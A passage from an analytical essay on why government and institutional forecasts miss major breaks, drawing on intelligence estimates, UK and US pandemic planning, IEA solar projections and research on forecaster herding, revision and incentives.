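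Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the series ever had a political agenda and called the accusations against its staff offensive, according to New York Times reporting cited in Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. He argued that without the series, the country might be unprepared for threats such as climate change. Other former officials said its material on climate change had become an obstacle to the Trump administration's support for fossil fuels.

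The fact sheet contains no examples from the draft, so outsiders cannot judge the accusation. It also mixes two complaints, that analysts shaped their findings to promote a policy and that the findings conflicted with the president's priorities. Shaping findings to promote a policy would violate the intelligence agencies' own standards, which require independence from political considerations. But a conflict with the president's priorities is no evidence that analysts did this, and removing a finding because of such a conflict would violate the same standards. Gabbard's office did not argue that earlier editions had been inaccurate, although it could have found evidence for this.

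A future administration would have difficulty restarting the series quickly. As Straight Arrow News points out, staff used to spend months on each edition under the outgoing president so that it could appear soon after the new president took office. The National Intelligence Council still exists and may produce classified long-range analysis, but the public can't check that analysis against events.

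### Warnings before the invasion of Ukraine

Intelligence agencies can do much better when they forecast only weeks or months ahead. From autumn 2021, US officials warned allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. In December they told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops, possibly early in 2022. On 18 February 2022, President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade and that Kyiv would be a target. Russian forces attacked six days later.

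US analysts were much less accurate about what would happen next. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in March 2022 that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment on his part. Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, told Congress the same week that analysts had expected Putin to underestimate Ukrainian resistance but had done less well at predicting the problems he would have with his own army.

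Several European services made the opposite error. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that the Americans had been right that Russia would attack Ukraine. French intelligence had thought conquest would be so costly that Russia would choose another option. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. These governments must have known an invasion was possible, because Washington had been warning them for months. They gave the possibility too little weight, and memories of the false US claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 probably made the warnings easier to doubt.

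The American and French errors were connected. Analysts who expected Ukraine to collapse could easily believe that Putin would invade, since he seemed likely to win, while those who expected fierce resistance had a reason to think he wouldn't. The French were right that an invasion would go badly for Russia, but they wrongly assumed that Putin could see this too. To predict both the invasion and how it would go, an analyst had to conclude that it would go badly and that Putin did not know this.

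So it helps for an outlook to estimate separately how likely someone is to take a drastic decision and how that decision would turn out. Misjudging the outcome had its own practical consequences, since governments that expected Ukraine to lose within days had little reason to send it heavy weapons in advance.

### How accurate intelligence forecasts are on average

The examples so far are famous, and people tend to remember intelligence forecasts that failed. David Mandel and Alan Barnes were more systematic in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). They scored 1,514 forecasts from the Canadian government unit, previously directed by Barnes, that assessed the Middle East and Africa. The forecasts came from reports written between 2005 and 2011, and most concerned events within about a year. The analysts had given numerical probabilities, so Mandel and Barnes could compare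 them with outcomes.

The analysts did very well. Their forecasts were well calibrated. They also discriminated well, giving clearly higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Differences in the probabilities accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in outcomes. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than their probabilities implied, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policy. The researchers could correct much of this underconfidence afterwards by moving the probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

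Mandel and Barnes studied one unit in one country, so other agencies may be better or worse. The forecasts also had much shorter horizons than those in *Global Trends*, so we can learn little from the results about accuracy 15 years ahead. But they are good evidence against the idea that intelligence analysts can't forecast at all.

Forecasters can score well on average and still miss nearly every war. Suppose analysts answer 500 questions, each about whether a particular pair of countries will go to war within a year, and 5 wars break out. An analyst who says 0% every time is wrong only 5 times and has a Brier score of 5/500 = 0.01. A colleague gives an 85% chance to each of the 5 wars and a 15% chance to each of the other 495 pairs. All of her forecasts are off by 0.15, so she scores 0.15² = 0.0225, more than twice as bad, even though only she gave any warning of the wars.

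Calibration does not solve this problem. A third analyst who says 1% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, because 1% of them go to war, but does not help identify which ones. The Canadian analysts clearly did better than that, because their discrimination was good. However, discrimination is also an average over all the questions, and most political questions have nothing to do with breaks. Analysts can fail to foresee a revolution and still earn an excellent score by correctly judging whether governments will survive the year, talks will resume or elections will take place on time.

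Researchers can score only the forecasts that analysts made, so an event that nobody asked about does not lower the average. The Arab uprisings began during the period that Mandel and Barnes studied, in the region the unit covered, but the overall score does not show whether the analysts saw them coming. To measure how well an agency anticipates such events, its managers would have to fix a list of questions about wars and uprisings in advance and score the answers separately. The questions would also have to cover many countries, because wars are rare.

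## Checking the record on pandemics

Governments warned of pandemics more clearly than they did of most wars or financial crises. UK officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk from 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, and they estimated its probability. They also had a national strategy, but ministers abandoned it almost as soon as the virus reached the country.

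Hallett (2024), who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded in its *Module 1 report* that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. She quotes a briefing that officials gave Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in July 2018. They put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. Their reasonable worst-case scenario was 750,000 deaths.

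A 3% annual chance comes to about 14% over five years and 26% over ten. The figure was a sensible base rate and high enough to justify preparing. But the briefing was misleading, because a minister could easily have read it as a 3% chance of 750,000 deaths. The 3% covered every influenza pandemic, mild or severe, while 750,000 deaths was an extreme case. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968, two of the three used for the estimate, killed far fewer people in the UK. The estimate also left out pandemics caused by other viruses.

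### Two scenarios with a gap between them

Before 2020, UK planners used only two reasonable worst-case scenarios for human infectious disease. One was an influenza pandemic and the other was an outbreak of some other new disease. Hallett gives the figures from three successive assessments, in which "casualties" are people harmed but not killed:

| Year | Influenza pandemic: deaths | Influenza pandemic: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
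|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

In the 2019 assessment, UK planners allowed for 4,100 times as many deaths from an influenza pandemic as from another new disease. Doctors later recorded Covid-19 on the death certificates of more than 200,000 people in the UK, even with lockdowns and vaccines. That is over 1,000 times the number of deaths planned for from a new disease, but about a quarter of the number planned for from an influenza pandemic. So the planners had imagined a disaster on this scale, but only from influenza.

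Health officials based the smaller scenario on the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease with one confirmed case in the UK. In 2013 an expert committee told them that another such event was likely, but that it could not estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. Officials still planned as if no new disease except influenza could spread much more widely than SARS had. Between 2008 and 2019 they repeatedly wrote that a national contingency plan for SARS existed. The inquiry asked for the plan, but the government did not produce one, and Hallett was not satisfied that one had ever existed.

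Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the assessments, told the inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to develop multiple pandemic scenarios. She said the system relied on general capabilities that officials could adapt quickly. Experts across the Western world also considered influenza the greatest threat, and Hallett accepts that it was and still is. But she rejects some witnesses' claim that Covid-19 was an unforeseeable "black swan". SARS had already spread between countries, and MERS, a deadlier coronavirus, had caused a large outbreak in South Korea in 2015. In 2018 the World Health Organization put both on its list of research priorities, along with an unknown "Disease X". Adding one scenario for a new virus of this kind that spread worldwide would probably have taken little extra work.

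### The inquiry's five criticisms of risk assessment

Hallett found five flaws in UK risk assessment. Officials relied on a single pandemic scenario, and they planned to deal with illness and death instead of preventing them. They did not properly consider how one emergency could set off others, or how the government's response could do harm. They neglected long-term weaknesses, such as poor health and poverty, that would leave some people much more exposed. They also did not connect their assessments to the staff, equipment and skills that the country would need.

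Officials did not expect to stop transmission, which helps to explain why they overlooked the harm that trying to stop it could do. Lockdown contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020, but nobody had assessed that risk beforehand. George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, said that as far as he knew no Western finance ministry had planned for asking a whole population to stay at home for months. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, had warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture connections between risks well enough.

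Hallett wants planners to give less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness, as the Royal Academy of Engineering had recommended in 2021. This is only partly convincing, because planners can't prepare equally for every conceivable catastrophe, and without probabilities they would need another way to choose between them. The UK's 3% estimate also wasn't the problem. Her evidence better supports a narrower rule, that an analyst who cannot estimate the likelihood of a severe event should say so and keep the event in the assessment.

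### How the influenza scenario limited the measures discussed

In their 2011 influenza strategy, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die without effective treatment. In a population of 67 million, that would mean 837,500 deaths (67 million × 0.5 × 0.025). They thought containing the virus would almost certainly be impossible, so they planned to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in the first 15 weeks.

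For other new diseases, they assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. They therefore planned to trace contacts only in outbreaks small enough for existing staff to handle. In a large outbreak, they expected the virus to spread despite any tracing. Under these assumptions, nobody needed to work out how to trace the contacts of many thousands of patients.

Duncan Selbie, then head of Public Health England, told the inquiry that his agency never planned to carry out mass testing or mass contact tracing. Its idea of a "large scale" outbreak was a few hundred cases. The health department had begun to study how East Asian countries used quarantine, but by September 2016 it had paused the work while it prioritised other tasks.

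Officials did discuss quarantine when they imagined a coronavirus. In February 2016 they held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. Participants asked about South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing on the South Korean outbreak and a comparison of the costs and benefits of quarantine and self-isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning the actions but never did, and it did not complete the briefing or the quarantine comparison. South Korea had built up its laboratory network after MERS, and its health workers quickly found and isolated Covid-19 patients in early 2020.

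Eight months after Alice, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of an influenza pandemic. Its organisers concluded that the UK's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. Because the exercise started so late in the outbreak, participants could not practise stopping the virus early. In February 2017 a ministerial committee asked officials to consider more radical measures against transmission, and whether non-essential workers should stay at home. The board set up to follow up on the exercise left both out of its work plan. The committee never met again, and the board did not meet for a year from November 2018.

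Hancock argued that the failure to plan for prevention was a much bigger mistake than planning for influenza. He had been health secretary for 18 months before Covid-19 and had not changed the strategy, so he has reason to blame a doctrine he inherited. Still, he is probably right that planners who had asked how to slow influenza would have taken testing and isolation more seriously. The two mistakes were related, because a planner who thought only about influenza could reasonably dismiss contact tracing and then fail to reconsider it for a slower virus. People with influenza usually infect others within two or three days, which leaves little time to find their contacts, whereas tracers at first had a few days longer with Covid-19.

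The UK record therefore contains more than one kind of miss. Officials gave considerable weight to influenza. They named coronaviruses too, but gave no weight to the possibility that one would cause a pandemic. And they did not act on many of the specific weaknesses that the Alice and Cygnus exercises exposed.

### Warnings and exercises in the United States

In the 2008 edition of *Global Trends*, US intelligence analysts described something closer to Covid-19. They wrote that a new, highly transmissible respiratory disease might emerge in a densely populated part of China or Southeast Asia, and they named the SARS coronavirus and avian influenza as possible causes. In January 2019 the director of national intelligence warned Congress that the country remained vulnerable to an influenza pandemic or another large outbreak, but neither warning included a probability.

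In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists carry a new avian influenza virus out of China and doctors detect the first US case in Chicago. Forecasters in the scenario expect 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die.

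The exercise exposed practical problems that would arise with almost any severe virus. HHS was supposed to lead the national response, but had no power to direct other departments and no money to reimburse them. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. American factories could not make enough masks, syringes or medicines, and other countries would be trying to buy the same goods. State officials were unsure how to ask the federal government for supplies.

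HHS staff had described these problems by October 2019 in a draft report marked for official use only. The final version is dated January 2020. Laboratory tests confirmed the first US case of Covid-19 on 20 January. President Trump signed the first emergency funding law, worth about $8.3 billion, 46 days later. Later in March the administration moved the lead role from HHS to the federal disaster agency, FEMA.

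Officials had only about five months to act on Crimson Contagion's warning, and they needed Congress to fix the funding. But some of the problems were older. HHS had organised the exercises because its responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika had shown that the country was poorly prepared for emergencies not led by FEMA.

The Crimson Contagion scenario began 47 days after the first US case, when the virus had already spread across the country. Cygnus began at almost the same point in its outbreak. Officials in both countries therefore practised managing a pandemic but skipped the earlier weeks, when testing and tracing could have done the most good.

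### The Global Health Security Index

In 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the first Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries on their readiness for outbreaks. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, covering areas such as prevention, detection and the health system. The United States ranked first, the UK second and the Netherlands third, according to Sustainable Development Report's *How much do we know about countries preparedness to respond to pandemics?*. The US scored 83.5 out of 100. The average was slightly above 40, and the index found no country fully prepared, according to NACCHO's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index*.

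The ranking was a poor guide to how countries fared in the first months of the pandemic. Think Global Health pointed out that Vietnam ranked 50th but was among the more successful countries at containing the virus. Among major EU countries and the UK, death rates were at first higher in countries with higher scores, and this relationship reversed only in 2021.

NTI's *New Study Shows Robust Pandemic Preparedness Strongly Linked to Lower COVID-19 Mortality* (2021) promotes research that found fewer deaths in countries with high scores. NTI has an obvious interest in that result, but there is good reason to look beyond the early figures, because richer countries usually test more people and record deaths more fully, which makes them look worse in unadjusted comparisons. But income per person predicted excess deaths in the European comparison about as well as the index did, so it is hard to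 know how much the index adds once a country's wealth is known.

A high score also can't show that a government will use its capabilities well. The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* acknowledges that the index had not considered data on testing and its implementation by individual US states. Hallett makes the more basic objection that the UK was well prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy, whose main aim was to manage deaths.

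### What the UK has changed

In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. Departments must now generate several scenarios when they assess a risk. But ministers kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for general emergency capabilities, because they think a demanding, plausible case shows what the country needs for many kinds of emergency. This makes sense for hospital beds or emergency staff but is less reassuring for testing and quarantine, which planners ignored because of an influenza scenario that was also demanding and plausible.

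Hallett had recommended moving responsibility for preparing for the largest emergencies from individual departments to the Cabinet Office. Ministers gave the Cabinet Office a bigger role but left the departments in the lead. Besides calling for red teams, she had asked for an independent statutory body to advise on preparedness, which she considered her most important recommendation. Ministers sidestepped it, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. They did promise to pilot, by 2026, a risk assessment based on preparedness instead of likelihood.

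The government replaced the 2011 strategy in March 2026, more than six years after Covid-19 emerged. The new *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (UK Government, 2026) covers pandemics in general and sets out improvements for England by 2030. According to National Health Executive, these include better mass testing and contact tracing services and larger stocks of laboratory chemicals. HEFMA's *Future pandemic preparedness stepped up in new strategy* puts the investment at about £1 billion.

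Officials had already used early findings from Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic simulation in UK history, to write the strategy. Every government department took part in the exercise in autumn 2025, with separate days for the emergence, containment and mitigation of an outbreak (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The organisers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a written answer published by the UK Parliament. Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Participants could therefore practise the early stages that Cygnus had skipped, and could not simply follow an influenza plan.

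Exercise Pegasus took place nine years after Exercise Cygnus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* calls for a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that a Pegasus phase on recovery would follow in the summer and a full report in the winter (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That report should name someone responsible for each weakness it identifies and set a deadline. The health department did neither for the actions from Exercise Alice.

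## Finding out why a break was missed

A reviewer can do much of the work of diagnosing a missed break with the published outlook and a calculator. It makes sense to start there, because forecasters leave out many breaks through the way they construct the outlook, even when nobody has misjudged the risk. If arithmetic doesn't explain the omission, the reviewer can examine the forecasters' model and then their institution. The last step is to ask whether anyone could have done better, because a missed break isn't always someone's fault.

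### Likeliest years and cumulative risk

Before Covid-19, UK officials put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any year. The most likely outcome for each year is therefore no pandemic. But at that rate, the chance of at least one is 46% over 20 years (1 − 0.97²⁰) and 78% over 50 years.

A forecaster who builds a baseline by picking the most likely outcome for each year will never include a pandemic, however long the baseline is. The path with no pandemic is arguably the best single guess, because it has a 22% chance of coming true over 50 years, compared with 0.7% for a path with one pandemic in a specified year. But it is still probably wrong, and planners who budget on it will probably run short of money.

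The political scientist Richard Betts tells a story about this kind of forecasting in a footnote to his 1978 article on intelligence failure, *Analysis, War, and Decision*. A British Foreign Office researcher, who reputedly served from 1903 to 1950, said that worriers came to him every year predicting war. He denied it each time and was "only wrong twice".

A second problem is that a few disasters account for much of the total cost. Suppose nine in ten pandemics cost 2% of one year's GDP and the tenth costs 30%. Over 30 years, the most likely total cost (the mode) is zero, because there is a 40% chance of no pandemic. The median is 2%, because a further 33% chance of a single mild pandemic takes the cumulative probability past 50%. The mean is 4.3%, because 30 years bring 0.9 pandemics on average, at an average cost of 4.8% each.

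A forecaster could defend any of these three figures as the central one. A finance ministry that wants to set aside enough money over many such periods needs the mean, and would set aside nothing if it used the mode. Hospital planners need to know about the 30% case, which none of the three figures shows.

The reviewer should find out which figure the forecasters published and whether they gave a probability for the event anywhere else. If a risk annex contained a reasonable probability, the forecasters understood the danger, and the fault lies in how they presented the probability or how planners read it.

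### Calm data and old assumptions

A model can also leave out an event because nothing like it happened in the data. If the chance of a pandemic is 3% a year, there is a 54% chance that the past 20 years of data contain none. Twenty years without one is weak evidence of safety, because even if the true risk were 14% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Makridakis argued in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy* that statistical forecasting relies on the structure of the data staying the same, and that forecasters tend to forget this or fail to say it. A reviewer can list the years of data used to fit the model and look for any event like the missed break. If there is none, refitting the model on a longer period or on data from other countries may help.

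Leaving out an important variable has a similar effect. The IMF's models before 2008 barely represented finance, so they could hardly forecast a financial crisis. A forecaster can check for this problem by setting an input to an extreme value and seeing whether the forecast responds.

In *Forecasting*, Ascher (1978) examined fifty years of expert forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He used the term "assumption drag" for continued reliance on a core assumption after evidence has shown it to be out of date. Its usual symptom is a run of errors in the same direction, because forecasters update their data but keep the old assumption. But when forecasts cover overlapping periods, their errors are not independent, so a run can mislead. One unexpected boom can make five successive five-year forecasts too low. It is more informative to write down when the forecasters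 adopted each core assumption, what evidence they had then, and what has happened since.

### The solar forecasts

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, underestimated solar power for about two decades. In 2000 it expected the world's total solar capacity to reach 18 gigawatts (GW) by 2020, according to an article republished by Energy Bulletin. Developers added 109 GW in 2019 alone. In the baseline of the IEA's 2018 outlook, annual additions fall to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). By 2025, actual annual additions were approaching 600 GW, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025).

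The short-term forecasts had the same fault. In 2020, IEA analysts expected solar additions to fall to just over 90 GW that year, partly because of Covid-19. Developers installed far more, and the analysts then forecast 145 GW for 2021 and 162 GW for 2022, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. Carbon Brief's *'Exceptional new normal'* (2021) reports that they raised their 2022 forecast for wind and solar together by 30% in about six months.

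Annual additions grew from 109 GW in 2019 to about 600 GW in 2025, an average of 33% a year, which means they doubled roughly every two and a half years. An analyst who held additions at their 2019 level would have expected a total of 654 GW over those six years. Steady growth of 33% gives a total of about 2,000 GW.

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey discusses a graph of these forecasts by his colleague Auke Hoekstra. Koomey explains that IEA analysts raised their starting point each year to match the latest data, then projected roughly flat annual additions from there. Annual additions had been growing rapidly for years, so with these seemingly cautious projections the IEA was in effect repeatedly predicting a break that didn't come, an immediate end to that growth.

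Koomey suspects that the analysts treated government policy as the main and perhaps only cause of growth. In the 2017 outlook, projected annual installations by 2040 were almost twice as high if governments renewed policies when they expired. But solar panels have also become 20–25% cheaper with each doubling of cumulative production. If the world started with 500 GW and added 100 GW a year for 20 years, the total would reach 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings, and panels would become 40–50% cheaper. It is hard to see why annual sales would stay flat while prices fell that far.

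He also suggests that the IEA's model may have had an arbitrary limit on the share of wind and solar power. When he and colleagues tested a US government energy model around 2000, he recalls, they found three levels of such limits, which held back wind power even when they assumed a high carbon tax. Outsiders could look for similar limits in other models if forecasters let them run the models with extreme inputs.

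A study described in pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) found that even the IEA's most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar growth. The IEA can fairly say that its baseline depended on a policy assumption and was never a pure forecast, but this defence is weaker because its more ambitious scenarios were also far too low.

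In both scenarios of its 2025 outlook, the IEA again projects that solar additions will average 540 to 650 GW a year to 2035, close to the 2025 level, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. It may be right this time, since it expects slowdowns in China and the United States, and every exponential trend ends eventually. But given the IEA's record, its analysts should explain what will stop the growth and why now.

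### Consensus, herding and slow revision

Some forecasters may also see a break coming, only for the published outlook to leave out their warning. A US National Intelligence Estimate combines the views of the intelligence agencies, as Ford describes in *Estimative Intelligence*. Suppose one agency gives a coup a 40% chance and five others give it 5%. All six can agree to call a coup "unlikely", and the reader never learns that one agency put the chance at 40%.

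In 1983 CIA director William Casey set up a panel to study the judgments that came before major historical surprises. According to *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019), a CIA analyst's essay on forecasting, the panel blamed the worst errors on forecasts of a single outcome that followed the prevailing wisdom, and described a "prejudice toward continuity". Early drafts and written dissents are the best evidence on whether drafting by consensus was to blame, because they can show whether someone removed the event from the forecast. If the event never appeared in a draft, the problem probably started earlier, in the model or the choice of questions.

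Herding is a different process, in which forecasters move towards the consensus to protect their reputations. An economist is more likely to lose her job for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with everyone else. *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984) found possible signs of herding. Similar forecasts don't prove herding, because people with the same data and models ought to agree. Better evidence would be a gap between the forecasts people sign and those they give anonymously, or movement towards last month's average when there has been no news.

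Forecasters may also revise too slowly, so that one revision helps to predict the next. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested for this in forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, a revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction.

Messina, Sinclair and Stekler (2014), in *What Can We Learn From Revisions to the Greenbook Forecasts?*, use a related test that a reviewer can run on any series of repeated forecasts:

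outcome − latest forecast = a₀ + a₁ × (latest forecast − previous forecast) + random error

A positive a₁ means forecasters revised too little. If a₁ is 0.5 and a₀ is zero, then after a cut from 3% to 2% the outcome will average 1.5%, so the forecasters should have cut further. A negative a₁ means they revised too much.

Messina and colleagues applied Nordhaus's test to Federal Reserve staff forecasts of growth, unemployment and inflation, mostly from 1975 to 2008. They found no significant sign of slow revision for any variable at any horizon, and a few signs of overreaction. Yet the staff predicted none of the recessions between 1965 and 2007, so an institution can evidently pass the test and still miss breaks.

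The evidence on the IMF is mixed. An and colleagues found that its staff tended to follow one cut in a growth forecast with another. But *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (Aktuğ and Rezghi, 2025) found that IMF forecasts overreact to news. It used data on more than 150 countries and more than ten economic variables, and this wider coverage may explain some of the difference.

Averaging can also make a group look slower to revise than its members. Suppose news arrives that should cut everyone's forecast from 3% to 1%. If half the group responds in spring and the rest in autumn, the average falls to 2% and then to 1%, even though each person made the full cut in one step. Where possible, a reviewer should run the test on individual forecasters.

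### False alarms and political clearance

Analysts who can estimate a risk well may still have reason not to warn about it. Suppose a false alarm does an analyst an amount of harm F, and a miss does an amount M. If the event has probability p, the expected harm to the analyst is (1 − p) × F from warning and p × M from staying silent, so the analyst gains by warning only when p is above F ÷ (F + M). If a false alarm does three times as much harm to a career as a miss, that threshold is 75%. For the public, though, a missed pandemic might do 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, in which case officials should want a warning at about 5%.

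Senior IMF staff described this kind of imbalance to the evaluators of the 2008 crisis. Bobby W. describes a related problem at US intelligence agencies, which mostly promote analysts for mastering approved methods rather than for being right.

Critics can also push an agency's threshold for warning back and forth. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes a cycle in which an agency blamed for a miss starts warning more readily, gets a reputation for crying wolf, and then becomes reluctant to warn. Critics attacked the US agencies for failing to connect the evidence before the September 2001 attacks, and then for making too many connections in their estimates of Iraqi weapons.

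Tetlock and Mellers distinguish an agency's threshold for raising an alarm from its skill, the ability to tell dangerous cases from safe ones. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also raises more false alarms, while greater skill can catch more events without adding false alarms. A reviewer who counts only misses will therefore mistake a lower threshold for greater skill.

A record of many misses and very few false alarms suggests that forecasters have a high threshold for predicting a break. Growth forecasts before recessions show this pattern, but any forecasts that average good and bad outcomes would show it too. To distinguish between these explanations, a reviewer needs the probabilities that analysts held privately. If they thought a recession had a 40% chance and published nothing about it, incentives partly explain the miss.

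Political clearance is harder to judge, because ministers and senior officials can have good reasons to question a draft. Tetlock and Mellers point out that asking analysts to take a second look is hard to distinguish from pressing them to change their answer, and that no commission had clearly defined politicization. The most useful evidence comes from comparing the text before and after clearance. Ordinary editing should change the assessment in both directions, so it is a poor explanation if nearly every change makes the government's policy look better. A reviewer can also compare the outlook with forecasts by people who needed no clearance, such as private economists.

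### Could anyone have done better?

These diagnoses all suggest remedies, but Betts argued in 1978 that no remedy could end surprise. Before an attack, the evidence is ambiguous and honest analysts read it differently. Reforms weaken as memories of the last disaster fade. Leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so Betts placed most of the blame for major failures on them, not on analysts. He also thought the popular solutions, including worst-case analysis and devil's advocates, were either impractical or likely to create new problems.

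Israel's experience in 1973 supports him. In May the Israeli command rated the chance of an attack by its neighbours higher than it would in October, but no attack came. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong, and he later complained that he could no longer argue effectively with his intelligence officers. In October he was right but couldn't persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked. It isn't obvious what rule would have helped, because a commander who trusted every alarm would have mobilised unnecessarily in May.

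Betts took the argument further in *Warning Dilemmas* (1983), arguing that experts are the best forecasters in normal times but the worst at foreseeing exceptions, because they have learned how a country or market usually behaves. In a later book, which FAS (the Federation of American Scientists) reviewed in 2007, he wrote more cautiously that a non-expert "may do better" in unusual situations. Johnston, in *Reducing Analytic Error*, similarly argues that narrow expertise makes experts' forecasts unreliable.

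This doesn't mean governments should replace their experts. Suppose 5 of 100 countries are about to have a revolution. The experts predict none, so they are right in 95 cases. A group of outsiders predicts 20, of which 3 happen, so it is right in 81. The outsiders have some skill, since 20 countries picked at random would include only one of the five on average. But they raise 17 false alarms to catch 3 revolutions, which is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about six times as much harm as a false alarm. A government also can't consult experts about the stable countries and outsiders about the rest, because nobody knows beforehand which countries are stable.

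Nassim Taleb, who popularised the term "black swan", doubts that anyone can measure the probabilities of such events, which puts him at odds with Tetlock.

Hindsight makes a reviewer's judgment unreliable. According to a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people who know how events turned out can't accurately reconstruct what they thought before, and understanding this does little to correct it. An accurate warning in the files is also weaker evidence than it seems, because in Betts's account, as Wirtz (2024) summarises it in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, accurate signals always exist somewhere in the system before a major failure. A fairer reviewer would collect every warning that reached the same desk that month and ask what distinguished the correct one from the rest.

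Statistics can carry the same bias. Messina and colleagues found that Federal Reserve staff overestimated growth in recessions when they forecast one to four quarters ahead. But anyone who picks out the worst quarters afterwards will find that the forecasts for them were too high. Someone who correctly predicts that a fair die will average 3.5 will still look too optimistic about the rolls that came up 1.

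The best test of Betts's argument is whether anyone with the same information did better at the time. US officials correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and shared their warnings with European governments that still doubted it, so that surprise was at least partly avoidable. Before most recessions, however, official and private forecasters did about equally badly. This could be because recessions are very hard to predict a year ahead, or because the whole profession used the same poor models.

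The reviewer then has to count the successful forecaster's false alarms. If a crash happens once in ten years, a commentator who predicts one every year will be right about it, but his warnings contain no information. A commentator who warned in only three of those years, including the right one, did better, because her warnings came true a third of the time, against a base rate of one in ten. One success is too few to rule out luck, so the count should cover as many years and countries as possible.

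The same applies to a forecasting method. Extending solar power's past growth rate would have produced much better forecasts than the IEA's. But in the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, and it had about 100. Extending every steep trend would produce many similar overestimates.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm, because the attacker may call off the attack once he has lost the advantage of surprise. Reviewers should look for evidence that he changed his plans, but they should not accept this explanation without evidence, because it could excuse every false alarm.

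The symptoms below can have more than one cause, so each comes with a check that could show the first diagnosis to be mistaken.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The event has a probability in a risk list but no place in the baseline | Forecasters published the likeliest path | Work out the chance of at least one such event over the whole period, and ask for the mean |
| The model cannot produce the event | Calm data or a missing variable | Refit it on a longer period or other countries, and try extreme inputs |
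| Errors run the same way in edition after edition | Assumption drag | Date each core assumption, and compare past forecasts with outcomes on a logarithmic scale |
| The event is in an early draft but not the final text | Drafting by consensus, or political clearance | Find out who removed it and whether the other changes also favoured policy |
| Forecasters agree closely and are wrong together | Herding, or shared data and models | Compare signed forecasts with anonymous ones |
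| One revision follows another in the same direction | Slow revision | Run Nordhaus's test on individual forecasters |
| There are many misses and hardly any false alarms | Heavier penalties for false alarms | Compare analysts' private probabilities with what they published |
| Nobody with the same information did better | The event was too hard to predict, or everyone shared an error | Look for forecasters who used other methods, and count their false alarms |

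## Reading what official outlooks now assume about AI

A reviewer can look for a break that an outlook leaves out before the target year arrives. With AI, it helps to start from the numbers, because forecasters may mention AI only once but make assumptions about it in several lines of a forecast. Data centres add to investment while companies are building them. Any productivity gains come later and raise output permanently. Share prices depend on how much of that gain investors expect, and unemployment depends on how many workers AI displaces and how quickly they find other jobs.

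### The US budget baseline

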